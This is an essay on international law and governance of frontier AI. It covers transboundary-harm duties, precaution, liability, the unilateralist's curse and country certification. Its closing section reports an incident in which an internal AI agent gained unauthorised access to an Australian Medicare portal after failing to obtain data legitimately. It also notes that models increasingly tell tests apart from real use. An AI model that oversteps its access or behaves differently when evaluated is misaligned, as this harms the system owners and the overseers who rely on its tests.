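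The permissive country must first make the company obtain permission. Neither California nor the European Union requires this before a developer trains a frontier model, so even the stricter laws in force today would fall short if the articles covered AI. The company also needs new permission for any major change, which might include connecting the model to laboratory equipment or publishing its trained parameters. Publication would make it an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run. The articles let a government withdraw permission from an operator that breaks the conditions, but this would be useless after publication because nobody can recall the copies.

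Before deciding, the government must obtain an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The company may write the assessment, but the government must have it evaluated and accept responsibility for its conclusions. An assessment like the EU's, which looks at risks "at Union level", would not be enough if it left out risks to Kenya.

The Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) require the government, if the assessment finds a significant risk, to notify every state likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind it. That may be one or two downstream countries for a dam, but it is nearly every country for a model that could help someone make a contagious virus. A detailed account of how the model helped with a virus might itself help somebody build one. The articles let the government withhold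 trade secrets and information vital to its national security, provided it shares as much as it can.

The government must then wait up to six months for replies before it decides, so a project with four months of training might take ten months. Developers will object that a rival in a country that ignores the articles could finish first. Six months is not long for a nuclear power or large dam project, but frontier models go out of date much faster.

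If the neighbour asks for talks, both governments must look in good faith for a fair balance of their interests. The articles list factors to weigh, several of which would matter a great deal for AI. The permissive country can point to the 8 lives a year that the project saves at home. The neighbour can ask whether a narrower model, without knowledge of viruses, would save the same patients, and it can offer to pay for extra safety testing. The standards the neighbour applies to similar projects also count, so it has a stronger case if it forbids such training at home than if it merely lacks the chips.

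If the talks fail, the permissive country may go ahead, because the Commission decided that any other rule would give the neighbour a veto. The permissive country must still take the neighbour's interests into account, and the neighbour keeps whatever other legal rights it has.

If a government skips these steps and notifies nobody, a state with reasonable grounds for concern can send it a documented request for notification. The permissive country must then either notify that state or explain in writing why it need not. If the explanation does not satisfy the other state, it can demand talks and ask for safety measures in the meantime, including, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the run. If the two sides have not agreed within six months on how to settle the dispute, either can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission. The commission's findings would not be binding, but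 they might help if the states mainly disagree about how likely harm is.

People abroad also benefit, because governments must inform the public likely to be affected and find out its views. This resembles the hearing that Miller prefers to a vote. Governments may not deny foreigners access to their courts because of nationality or because the injury would happen elsewhere. If the model escapes its developer's control, the permissive country must tell the states at risk without delay.

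### Why a vote is no defence

During the American Civil War, a private shipyard in England built the *Alabama*, a warship that destroyed Union merchant ships. Britain was neutral and should have stopped it from leaving. Britain argued before an arbitration tribunal in 1872 that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that the duty also required a neutral state to change its laws if they were too weak. Britain paid $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships.

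The Commission's articles on state responsibility, also from 2001, make this a general rule. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006) reprints them. Under article 3, whether a state has acted wrongfully depends on international law, even if its own law permits the act. Under article 32, a state that has committed a wrong cannot use its domestic law as a reason not to stop or make amends. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has a similar rule for treaty obligations.

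A parliament is an organ of the state, so its vote counts as the state's own act. A government therefore cannot excuse itself to a foreign state by saying that its parliament voted for the policy. A federal government also cannot excuse itself by citing a constitution that leaves AI safety to its states or provinces. If due diligence required licensing frontier models, and Congress forbade every American authority to license them, the statute itself would breach international law.

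The rule still leaves a democracy room to set its own policy, because it applies only once the state has failed in its duty, and a permissive law is not automatically a failure. Parliament can choose between licences, inspections and strict liability for developers, and can accept more danger than its neighbours would like if its precautions are proportionate to the risk. A fair vote may also show how much the project matters to the country, which is one of the interests the two governments have to balance, but it cannot show that the precautions were adequate.

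A defender of national choice may object that a parliament's decision should not yield to customary law, which grows out of what governments do and accept, because many of those governments were never elected. One answer is that the rules protecting the parliament from foreign interference are also customary, and unelected governments helped to make those too. A government that cites sovereignty when it rejects a global AI regulator cannot easily dismiss the limits that come with sovereignty.

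The rule that domestic law cannot excuse a breach of international law establishes responsibility more reliably than it changes what states do. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of Mexican citizens whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that state courts did not have to obey the order unless Congress made it domestic law. Texas executed José Medellín, one of those citizens, that August. The United States had no excuse under international law, but its constitutional law still allowed the execution.

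### Precaution and the right to life

Due diligence is hard to apply when experts disagree about whether a danger exists. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states must regulate the risk of human extinction from AI despite such disagreement. They begin with the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

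Their argument needs the precautionary principle to apply beyond the environment and to impose a duty. To show that it applies more widely, they cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the World Trade Organization's rules on food safety, and European court decisions on public health. To show that it imposes a duty, they rely mainly on the law of the sea. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of due diligence, so that a state sponsoring seabed mining would breach its obligations if it ignored plausible signs of danger. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution by an association of legal scholars and judges, also makes precaution part of due diligence where harm could be serious or irreversible. But the chamber's view and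 the resolution both concern the environment, and the resolution covers only places such as the high seas and the atmosphere outside national airspace.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge opposing authorities. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst confines it to the environment. Others read it as allowing, but not requiring, a cautious government to restrict a product before the evidence is in. That reading would help a strict country defend its rules against a trade complaint but would place no obligation on a permissive one.

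The most demanding version would make developers prove their models safe before selling them, much as Häggström proposes. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because developers hold most of the relevant information, but they concede that it lacks enough international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice refused to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof.

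The case also draws on the right to life, partly because human rights bodies can hear complaints that no other international court could. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that governments must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies, and that a government can violate the right even if nobody dies. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for harm to people abroad from activities on its territory. Together, these positions suggest that a nurse in Nairobi, for example, might have a claim against a foreign government that left a dangerous developer unregulated.

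Her claim would face serious obstacles. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia to show that a threat ten or fifteen years away can count, but the Committee found no violation of the right to life in that case and upheld the complaint on other rights. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, has long denied that its obligations under the main civil rights treaty extend beyond its own territory, so it is among the hardest governments to challenge this way.

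Critics such as Thierer object that the precautionary principle leaves out what is lost by saying no. Druzin and colleagues reply that even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the principle's best-known critics, accepts it for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good reply to someone who opposes AI regulation for the sake of cheaper software, but it is less effective against someone who, like Aaronson, thinks AI might prevent other catastrophes. In that case, going ahead with AI and delaying it could both be disastrous, and the principle does not favour either.

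### Who pays after a disaster

A state that took proper care has not broken the duty, so under these rules it owes nothing for harm that happens anyway. In its 2011 opinion, the sea tribunal accepted this result for seabed mining and suggested a trust fund for damage that would otherwise go uncompensated. A state that failed to take care would have to pay only for damage its failure caused, and the victims would have to prove the connection. That could be very difficult if the damage came from a virus that a stranger designed with an AI model's help.

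The Commission tried to close part of this gap in 2006 with its principles on the allocation of loss. Under these principles, each state should ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims of transboundary damage, normally by making the operator liable without proof of fault. Operators should carry insurance or other financial security, industries may need to set up common funds, and the state should ensure that more money is available if these run out. The state should also give foreign victims the same access to its courts as its own citizens have. The General Assembly took note of the principles, but they are only recommendations.

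Insurance would cover little of the harm from the hypothetical disaster. A $10 billion policy would pay $10,000 for each of the million people killed in the two countries. The principles suit accidents that a solvent company and its insurers can pay for without going bankrupt.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that liability tied to territory also fails for much smaller AI harms. One of her examples is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Although there was one victim and one false statement, it was unclear which country's courts and laws applied. In another, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model, and the chatbot gives patients bad advice. The patients can probably sue the local company, but it is legally unclear whether the American developer owes them anything.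 Countries also differ in how much compensation they award and in whether their courts can handle such a case.

No single state has the money or institutions to respond to a catastrophe. Tran looks for models in funds for people injured by vaccines, responses to financial crises and the treaties on nuclear accidents. The nuclear treaties direct every claim to the plant's operator, so victims don't have to work out which of several companies was to blame. The operator must carry insurance and pay even without proof of fault.

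Choosing the equivalent of the operator is harder for AI, because developers, data centres and the businesses that adapt a model may all contribute to the harm, and each may be in a different country. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should insure a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. She does not propose a particular scheme, because she expects rivalry between the leading AI countries to block a binding agreement.

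### Whether the duty covers AI at all

The 2001 articles apply only to harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude the effects of economic policy, such as a rise in interest rates. The danger must also come from the physical nature of the activity. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile will explode by accident, but not the risk that somebody will use the weapons in a war.

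Under this distinction, the articles would fit AI accidents better than AI misuse, even though misuse is one of the dangers that most worries governments. If a model escapes its developer's control and shuts down a foreign hospital's equipment, the accident resembles the exploding stockpile, although the model spreads as information instead of fire. If a terrorist uses the model to make a virus, the case looks more like the use of the weapons, because a person chose to do it. An AI agent that copies medical records from a foreign database may have no physical effect at all.

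Someone who relies on the duty can turn instead to *Corfu Channel*, which has no such limit and concerned a deliberate hazard. But *Corfu Channel* covers only what a government knowingly allows. A government that has never heard of the terrorist does not knowingly allow the attack, unless it is enough to know that the model can help such people. Pemmaraju himself thinks parts of the duty could extend to cyberattacks, and cites the legal scholar Akiko Takano's argument that cyberattacks raise many of the same concerns as pollution.

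Neil McDonald (2019), in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law*, makes the more general objection that states have no free-standing duty of due diligence, only duties of care within particular rules, such as the one on environmental damage. If he is right, nobody can apply the due diligence standard from a case about a river to AI without first finding a rule that covers AI.

Governments have already had this argument about cyberspace. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, but presented this as a voluntary norm. The Netherlands and France regard due diligence in cyberspace as a legal obligation. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to support a general obligation, and Britain took a similar view. Customary law depends on what states accept, so the doubts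 of the United States, which has so many of the leading AI developers, carry weight, though it has no veto.

As of December 2026, no international court appears to have applied the duty to prevent harm to other states to AI. A case against one of the leading AI countries would be hard to bring, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. The Court can give an advisory opinion without their consent. The General Assembly requested the Court's climate opinion by resolution in 2023, and a majority of its members could request another on what duties a country has to other countries before it lets a company train a dangerous model.

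## The case for a common minimum with national differences above it

Even if the Court gave such an opinion, each government would still decide for itself what reasonable care requires, at least until another state challenged it. Advocates of a common minimum want governments to agree in advance on a level of safety that every country must meet but may exceed. Governments would have to decide which questions the minimum covers, how demanding it is and who checks that countries meet it.

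### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level of government that can deal with the problem. A village can decide where to put a playground, but it cannot clean a river that three countries pollute. Pope Pius XI set out the idea in 1931 as a limit on the state, and the European Union's members later wrote it into their treaties. Outside the areas reserved for the Union, it may act only if its members cannot achieve an aim well enough themselves and the Union can achieve it better.

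Subsidiarity justifies giving a decision to a world body only if national governments fail to control a danger and the world body would do better. Someone like Thierer can therefore accept the principle and still oppose a global AI regulator, because it might handle the danger even worse. The principle also limits how much authority moves to the higher level. Countries may need a common test of whether a model can help design a virus without needing a common fine for companies that skip it.

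AI questions differ in whether a country can protect itself by deciding wisely, whatever other countries do. A country can settle alone whether its schools use chatbots or its police use facial recognition, because if its neighbour decides badly, the harm falls on the neighbour's own pupils and suspects. But no Kenyan law can protect Kenyans from a virus that somebody designs with a foreign model. The release of a dangerous open-weight model is also a question no country can settle alone, since nobody can recall the model. Other questions have both a national and a shared part. Each health ministry can license medical chatbots for itself, but a fault in the underlying model will appear in every country that uses it, so the ministries need one another's incident reports.

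*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sorts nine policy areas by four factors that give governments a reason to cooperate. The first is spillovers across borders. The second is regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move their work to wherever the rules are weakest. The third is that some governments lack the staff and expertise to regulate AI, and the fourth is that companies and regulators benefit when different countries' systems and rules work together.

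A project involving the Centre for Future Generations found strong benefits from international cooperation in five areas: oversight of companies that supply computing power, content provenance (tracing where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The centre's summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, would leave those four to national governments or to lighter cooperation.

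These factors describe what governments could gain from cooperating, not what they owe people abroad. Common labels for AI-generated images would be convenient, but a country that uses a different label hardly endangers its neighbours. Bias can do serious harm abroad, but a health ministry can refuse a biased product. A safety minimum could therefore cover fewer than the five areas. It would need evaluations, incident reports and risk management, and probably some oversight of computing power, but it could leave content labels to standards bodies.

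### When ten countries each accept 1 percent

Suppose ten countries each permit a project with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would strike everyone on Earth. If the risks are independent, the chance of no disaster is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4 percent. Everyone therefore bears a risk of about 9.6 percent, including the voters in the ten countries, who each approved a risk of 1 percent.

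Those voters cannot solve the problem through national rules alone. If one country cancelled its project, its citizens would still face a risk of about 8.6 percent from the other nine. Voters who want to limit their risk to 1 percent can do so only if other countries agree to limit the risk from their own projects. This is a good argument to put to defenders of national choice because it relies on their own premise that voters should choose how much AI risk they live with.

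To keep the combined risk to 1 percent, the ten countries would each have to stay at about 0.1 percent. If ten more countries then started projects at the same level, the total would rise to about 2 percent. A limit on each country's risk therefore doesn't cap the total unless the parties tighten it as more projects start. They would also have to decide whether a country of 5 million people gets the same share of the allowed risk as India.

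The 9.6 percent figure holds only if the ten projects' risks are independent. Suppose all ten use the same training method, and the only danger is a 1 percent chance that the method produces models nobody can control. Then either all ten fail or none does, and the combined risk is 1 percent. At the other extreme, the combined risk would be 10 percent if no two of the disasters could both happen, and it can't be higher than that. Developers copy one another's methods, so the true figure for similar projects is probably between 1 and 9.6 percent. When projects share a cause of failure, each country can excuse its own project because it adds little to the danger the other nine already create, but if all ten countries do this, the danger remains.

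### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten countries could each carry out a project that would do more harm than good. Each studies the project honestly but has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the model, no actor is selfish, and each is as likely to underestimate the project's value as to overestimate it. The underestimates don't prevent the harm, because one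 actor who overestimates the value enough can go ahead alone. In one of the paper's examples, nineteen of the twenty most technologically advanced nations decide against cooling the planet with sulphate particles, but the twentieth does it anyway and changes the climate for everyone.

Obeying the law solves the problem among scientists in one country, because the legislature decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the problem then recurs between countries, since the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. Fair elections don't prevent this. In the ten-country example, even if every electorate voted fairly and judged correctly nine times out of ten, at least one country would probably still allow the dangerous project.

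Requiring several countries to approve a project would help, but it could also block good projects. The table assumes that each country has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a project, whether it is good or bad, and that countries' errors are independent.

| Approvals needed, out of ten | Chance that a dangerous project goes ahead | Chance that a safe project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | under 0.01% |
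| 2 | 26% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 65% |

If all ten countries must approve, the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse and cite the Security Council's vetoes as an example. A majority vote does well in their model because a few extreme judgements cannot determine the result.

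The table is too optimistic if countries make the same mistakes. If all ten countries rely on one flawed test from the developer, they will all approve the dangerous project or all reject it. The project then has a 10 percent chance of going ahead under every rule, so there is no curse, but voting doesn't help either. A common minimum that required every country to use a single official test would create the same problem, by replacing many separate errors with one shared error. Countries would do better to agree on what a model must not be able to do, and let several evaluators test for it in different ways.

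Ten is also too high a number for today. With two countries able to build the most dangerous models, the chance of a wrongful go-ahead is 19 percent. That chance would rise if more countries gained the ability, or if several companies in a permissive country could each decide for themselves. The risk is higher than this calculation suggests when governments favour their own citizens, as in the hypothetical case.

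Mavericks such as Daniel Ellsberg are the obvious counterexample. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* says people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have helped humanity overall, perhaps because people in the past deferred too much to authority. They add that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, such as the landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. A maverick's mistake with AI could expose every country to a pandemic, while a bad leak, though it can be very damaging, usually does not.

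Countries can sometimes act together before they hold a vote or sign a treaty. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But the researchers who agreed to it came from one country and one profession, and no company stood to lose a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

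### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed design for a common minimum. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual projects. The design borrows features from the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and action against money laundering.

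Member governments would agree on minimum standards. Each would put them into its own law, and its own regulator would supervise the developers on its territory. The new organisation would check whether each country's laws and supervision were good enough. If a country failed, the others could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI and stop selling it specialised chips.

Bans on trade with uncertified countries usually face a collective action problem, because each country would prefer that others bear the cost of enforcement. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by coordinating with one another. A strict country could also set conditions on access to its own market, but a developer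 could give up that one market more easily than all the members' markets.

Suppose the members in the hypothetical case set the maximum yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 1 million, a tenth of the project's present risk. The precautions delay the medicine, so the project now saves 2 lives a year at home instead of 8, and still none abroad. The permissive country's net gain falls from 3 lives a year to 1.5, while the neighbour's loss falls from 5 to 0.5. Together they go from losing 2 lives a year to gaining 1. The permissive country has a reason to refuse because it gives up 1.5 lives a year, but the neighbour gains three times as much and could offer something in return. Above the minimum, the permissive country may still allow the project and the neighbour may still ban such work at home.

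Nobody can yet estimate the odds well enough to apply such a limit, so a workable minimum would have to specify tests, security measures and conditions for stopping. These would approximate a level of risk without stating one.

The design covers only civilian AI, which leaves a large gap. Trager and colleagues exclude systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies, and thought that military arms control would take longer. They may be right, but a government that disliked the minimum could avoid it by moving a project into its defence ministry.

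Trager has since been less definite about the right form of agreement. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime and an international monopoly over the technology, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, but it might erode national sovereignty.

### The call of September 2026

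Governments have begun to ask for parts of a common minimum. The twenty-country statement of 21 September, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands. Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

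The signatories extend beyond rich democracies. They include leaders or ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, along with the president of the European Commission. The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Britain, France, Japan or India, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

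The call stayed open to other leaders, but by early December no other government appears to have announced that it had signed. On 9 November, four countries that had not signed the call, Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, joined five that had in signing the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration cites the call as part of its groundwork. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so American developers accepted commitments that their government did not. The companies promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use, which goes further than testing before deployment.

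The Paris signatories also promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. For now, they commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which lets each country keep its own. The agreement therefore promotes cooperation among national rules but does not yet set a minimum that all of them must meet. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

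Governments can also make agreements in pairs. Three days after Paris, Britain and Norway agreed to share methods for testing AI and to make international rules more compatible. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no legal rights or obligations. Ten countries would need 45 such agreements to cover every pair, which is one reason to prefer a single minimum.

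### Sovereignty, experiments and the price of agreement

The US government rejects global governance of AI, and any binding minimum would take some decisions away from parliaments. Advocates can reply that parliaments have already lost control of much of the risk their citizens bear. In the ten-country example, a parliament that joined would give up the freedom to run a 1 percent risk of its own and gain protection from the nine risks run by other countries. A country would lose more than it gained by joining if it expected to be the only one taking risks, or thought the dangers were imaginary.

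The objection that a common minimum limits experimentation is stronger than it first appears. Countries could still try licensing, strict liability or yearly audits above the minimum and learn from one another. But they could not try rules weaker than the minimum, and some of those trials might show that a precaution was useless. Without them, an unnecessary rule could survive for decades. However, people in other countries would share the consequences of a failed trial.

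Agreement is also slow. Dennis and colleagues call international cooperation "complex and costly", so they want to reserve it for the areas where it helps most. A parliament can repeal a mistake in a week, while changing a treaty with fifty members may require most of them to agree. California reviews its definition of a frontier model every year, and a treaty that fixed a computing threshold in its main text could hardly be updated that often. The members could put the technical limits in an annex and let a panel of experts revise it. That would be faster, but each revision would move power from elected parliaments to the panel. Requiring governments to confirm major changes would restore some control but also some of the delay.

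Strict countries worry instead that companies will treat the minimum as all that anyone can reasonably ask of them. A developer could tell the European Parliament that it meets the world standard and needs no further rules. This argument will sometimes work. But developers can already point to countries with no rules at all, and a minimum would narrow the gap between strict and lax countries' rules that makes strict laws expensive.

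### Who would write the minimum

Powerful countries could write a minimum to suit themselves. They might set it so low that it barely affects their own companies, or so high that no newcomer can compete. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the bodies that Trager and colleagues take as a model, has about forty members but also assesses the money-laundering rules of many other countries. Its standards may be sensible, but most of the governments that have to follow them are not members.

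Trager and colleagues want the new organisation's board to include representatives of countries without frontier developers, along with technical experts and civil society groups. Fairness is one reason for this. Another is that a vote limited to capable countries would be skewed towards those that liked the project from the start. As Bostrom and colleagues observe, some actors cannot carry out a project only because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. However, a board with many cautious members might drive away the leading countries, and a minimum standard without them would do little. The standard will probably end up close to what those countries can tolerate. Kenya would be safer with that standard than with none, but Kenyans could still say that they did not choose the remaining risk.

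Enforcement could also hurt poorer countries. A Kenyan flower exporter might lose European customers because its delivery software runs on a model from an uncertified country, even though the exporter never endangered anyone. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could monitor companies for governments that want this, and that it or a separate body could share safe AI technology. Those measures would make joining cheaper, but they wouldn't help the exporter unless the rules also allowed time to change suppliers or exempted goods that make only trivial use of AI.

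Some people who accept a limit on their parliament's freedom would object to letting unelected governments help set it, and several signatories of the September call are not democracies. But a virus that escapes from an autocracy's project is just as infectious, so a minimum that covered only democracies would leave out much of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues discuss excluding an actor from a vote if it intends to ignore the result. Under that test, a dictatorship that accepts inspections could vote and a democracy that refuses them could not. The test does nothing for the dictatorship's own citizens, whose government may accept risks for them that they never had a chance to reject.

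### Checking that countries comply

A common minimum does little good if countries can secretly ignore it, but close inspection could expose developers' trade secrets. Trager and colleagues leave contact with companies mainly to national regulators, partly to keep those secrets from foreign inspectors. But a regulator may want its own country's leading company to succeed, and the international organisation would depend on what the regulator chose to find out. Trager and colleagues also recommend exploring a register of specialised AI chips and their owners, which might reveal a large undeclared project but not what the chips were computing.

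Even imperfect compliance could help. If ten countries each promised to cut an independent 1 percent risk to 0.1 percent, and two of them cheated by staying at 1 percent, the combined risk would fall from 9.6 percent to about 2.8 percent. The cheating would keep the group from reaching its goal, but everyone, including citizens of the two cheating countries, would be much safer than before.

The result is very different if two countries create most of the danger. Suppose the two countries with the leading AI developers each impose an independent 4 percent risk and the other eight impose 0.25 percent each, for a combined risk of 9.7 percent. If only the eight join and cut their risks tenfold, the total falls to about 8 percent. If only the two leaders do so, it falls to about 2.8 percent. Neither the September call nor the Paris declaration includes the United States or China, so both resemble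 the case in which only the eight join. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China.

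## How AI risk crosses borders and whether strict rules can keep it out

Unless the leading AI countries join a common minimum safety standard, a country with strict rules has to rely mainly on its own laws. How well these laws protect its people depends on how the danger would reach them. A country can block a danger at its border if rules it enforces on its own territory stop the danger from arriving. Patching software and preparing hospitals for an epidemic only limit the damage after the danger has arrived.

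Letting each country choose its own AI safety rules is much easier to defend if countries can block most AI dangers, because each one then sets its own level of risk.

### Products sold abroad

Countries with strict AI rules have the most control over products that companies want to sell to their people. In December 2025, OpenAI launched "OpenAI for Australia", a nationwide programme with local partners (OpenAI, 2025). A government can attach conditions to such a business or refuse it. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, quotes Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, who wants Australia to tell AI companies they must follow its rules to operate there.

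Such conditions work because a seller needs customers and contracts, which local courts have jurisdiction over. Some people will get around a ban by connecting through another country, but a hospital is unlikely to run its wards on a service it has to access that way.

Knowing which products to refuse is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, finds that tests before release don't reliably predict how risky a model will be in use, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A careful regulator may therefore approve a dangerous product, though it can order the seller to withdraw the product later.

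Keeping an AI model out of a country protects people best from the model's ordinary failures, such as misleading medical advice and faulty code, because these mostly hurt its users. The worst dangers of frontier AI can also reach people in countries where nobody uses the model.

### Misuse by people elsewhere

If a country bans a model, a criminal abroad can still use it to attack that country's hospitals. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. But most of the evidence on attackers comes from incident reports and companies' own monitoring, which rarely show whether AI changed the outcome.

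A strict country cannot block this misuse at its border. A ban could even weaken its defences, because the hospital's security team would lose a useful tool that the criminal still had. An exemption for security work would reduce this problem if the developer were still willing to supply such a small market.

Developers can do more to prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe companies blocking accounts linked to known attackers and using automated filters to catch requests for malicious software. These measures protect people everywhere, but only the developer, or a government with authority over it, can keep them in place. A Kenyan hospital's security therefore depends partly on how seriously a company in California takes these measures.

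### Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

Account blocking doesn't work on an open-weight model, because its users don't need an account. Bengio and colleagues note that its safeguards are also easier to remove, and that attackers can run it offline, where no one is monitoring them. A strict country could order websites to delete the files and punish businesses that use the model. That might keep the model out of the country's banks and schools, but an attacker in another country would still have a copy.

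The only reliable time to stop a dangerous open-weight model is before its release, when only the developer and the governments with authority over it can act. People in other countries have no vote on that decision, and even voters in the permissive country cannot reverse it later, because a stricter parliament elected the following year could not withdraw the model.

The best figures on openly available tools concern specialised AI for biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23 percent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5 percent were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. Another study found that only 3 percent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Laws that identify frontier models by the computing power used in training probably miss most of these tools, so even a country with a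 strict frontier law may be the source of some of them.

A high potential for misuse doesn't mean that anyone has misused the tools. Open release also has large benefits, including giving researchers with little money access to models they could not build. A rule that stopped open release would protect a laboratory in Nairobi from some risks but might deprive it of its best tools.

### The Medicare case

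The clearest recent example of an agent acting on foreign systems comes from Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled these documents in parliament on 23 November 2026 at a senator's request.

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened during internal training and evaluation, so OpenAI was not selling the agent in Australia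 or anywhere else.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
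| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discusses the breach publicly | 97 |

Albanese initially dated the breach to 18 July, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but the tabled documents date it to 19 June.

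No personal records are known to have left the portal. The portal held totals on health spending and drug subsidies, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also accessed websites belonging to three other Australian agencies, two in health and one in crime statistics. OpenAI said the models took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four agencies.

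Australia was exposed to the agent even though no Australian official had approved it and no Australian customer had bought it. A law requiring companies to test products before selling them in Australia would not have covered it. In a Lowy Institute poll that June, which Pearlman cites, 64 percent of Australian respondents already thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

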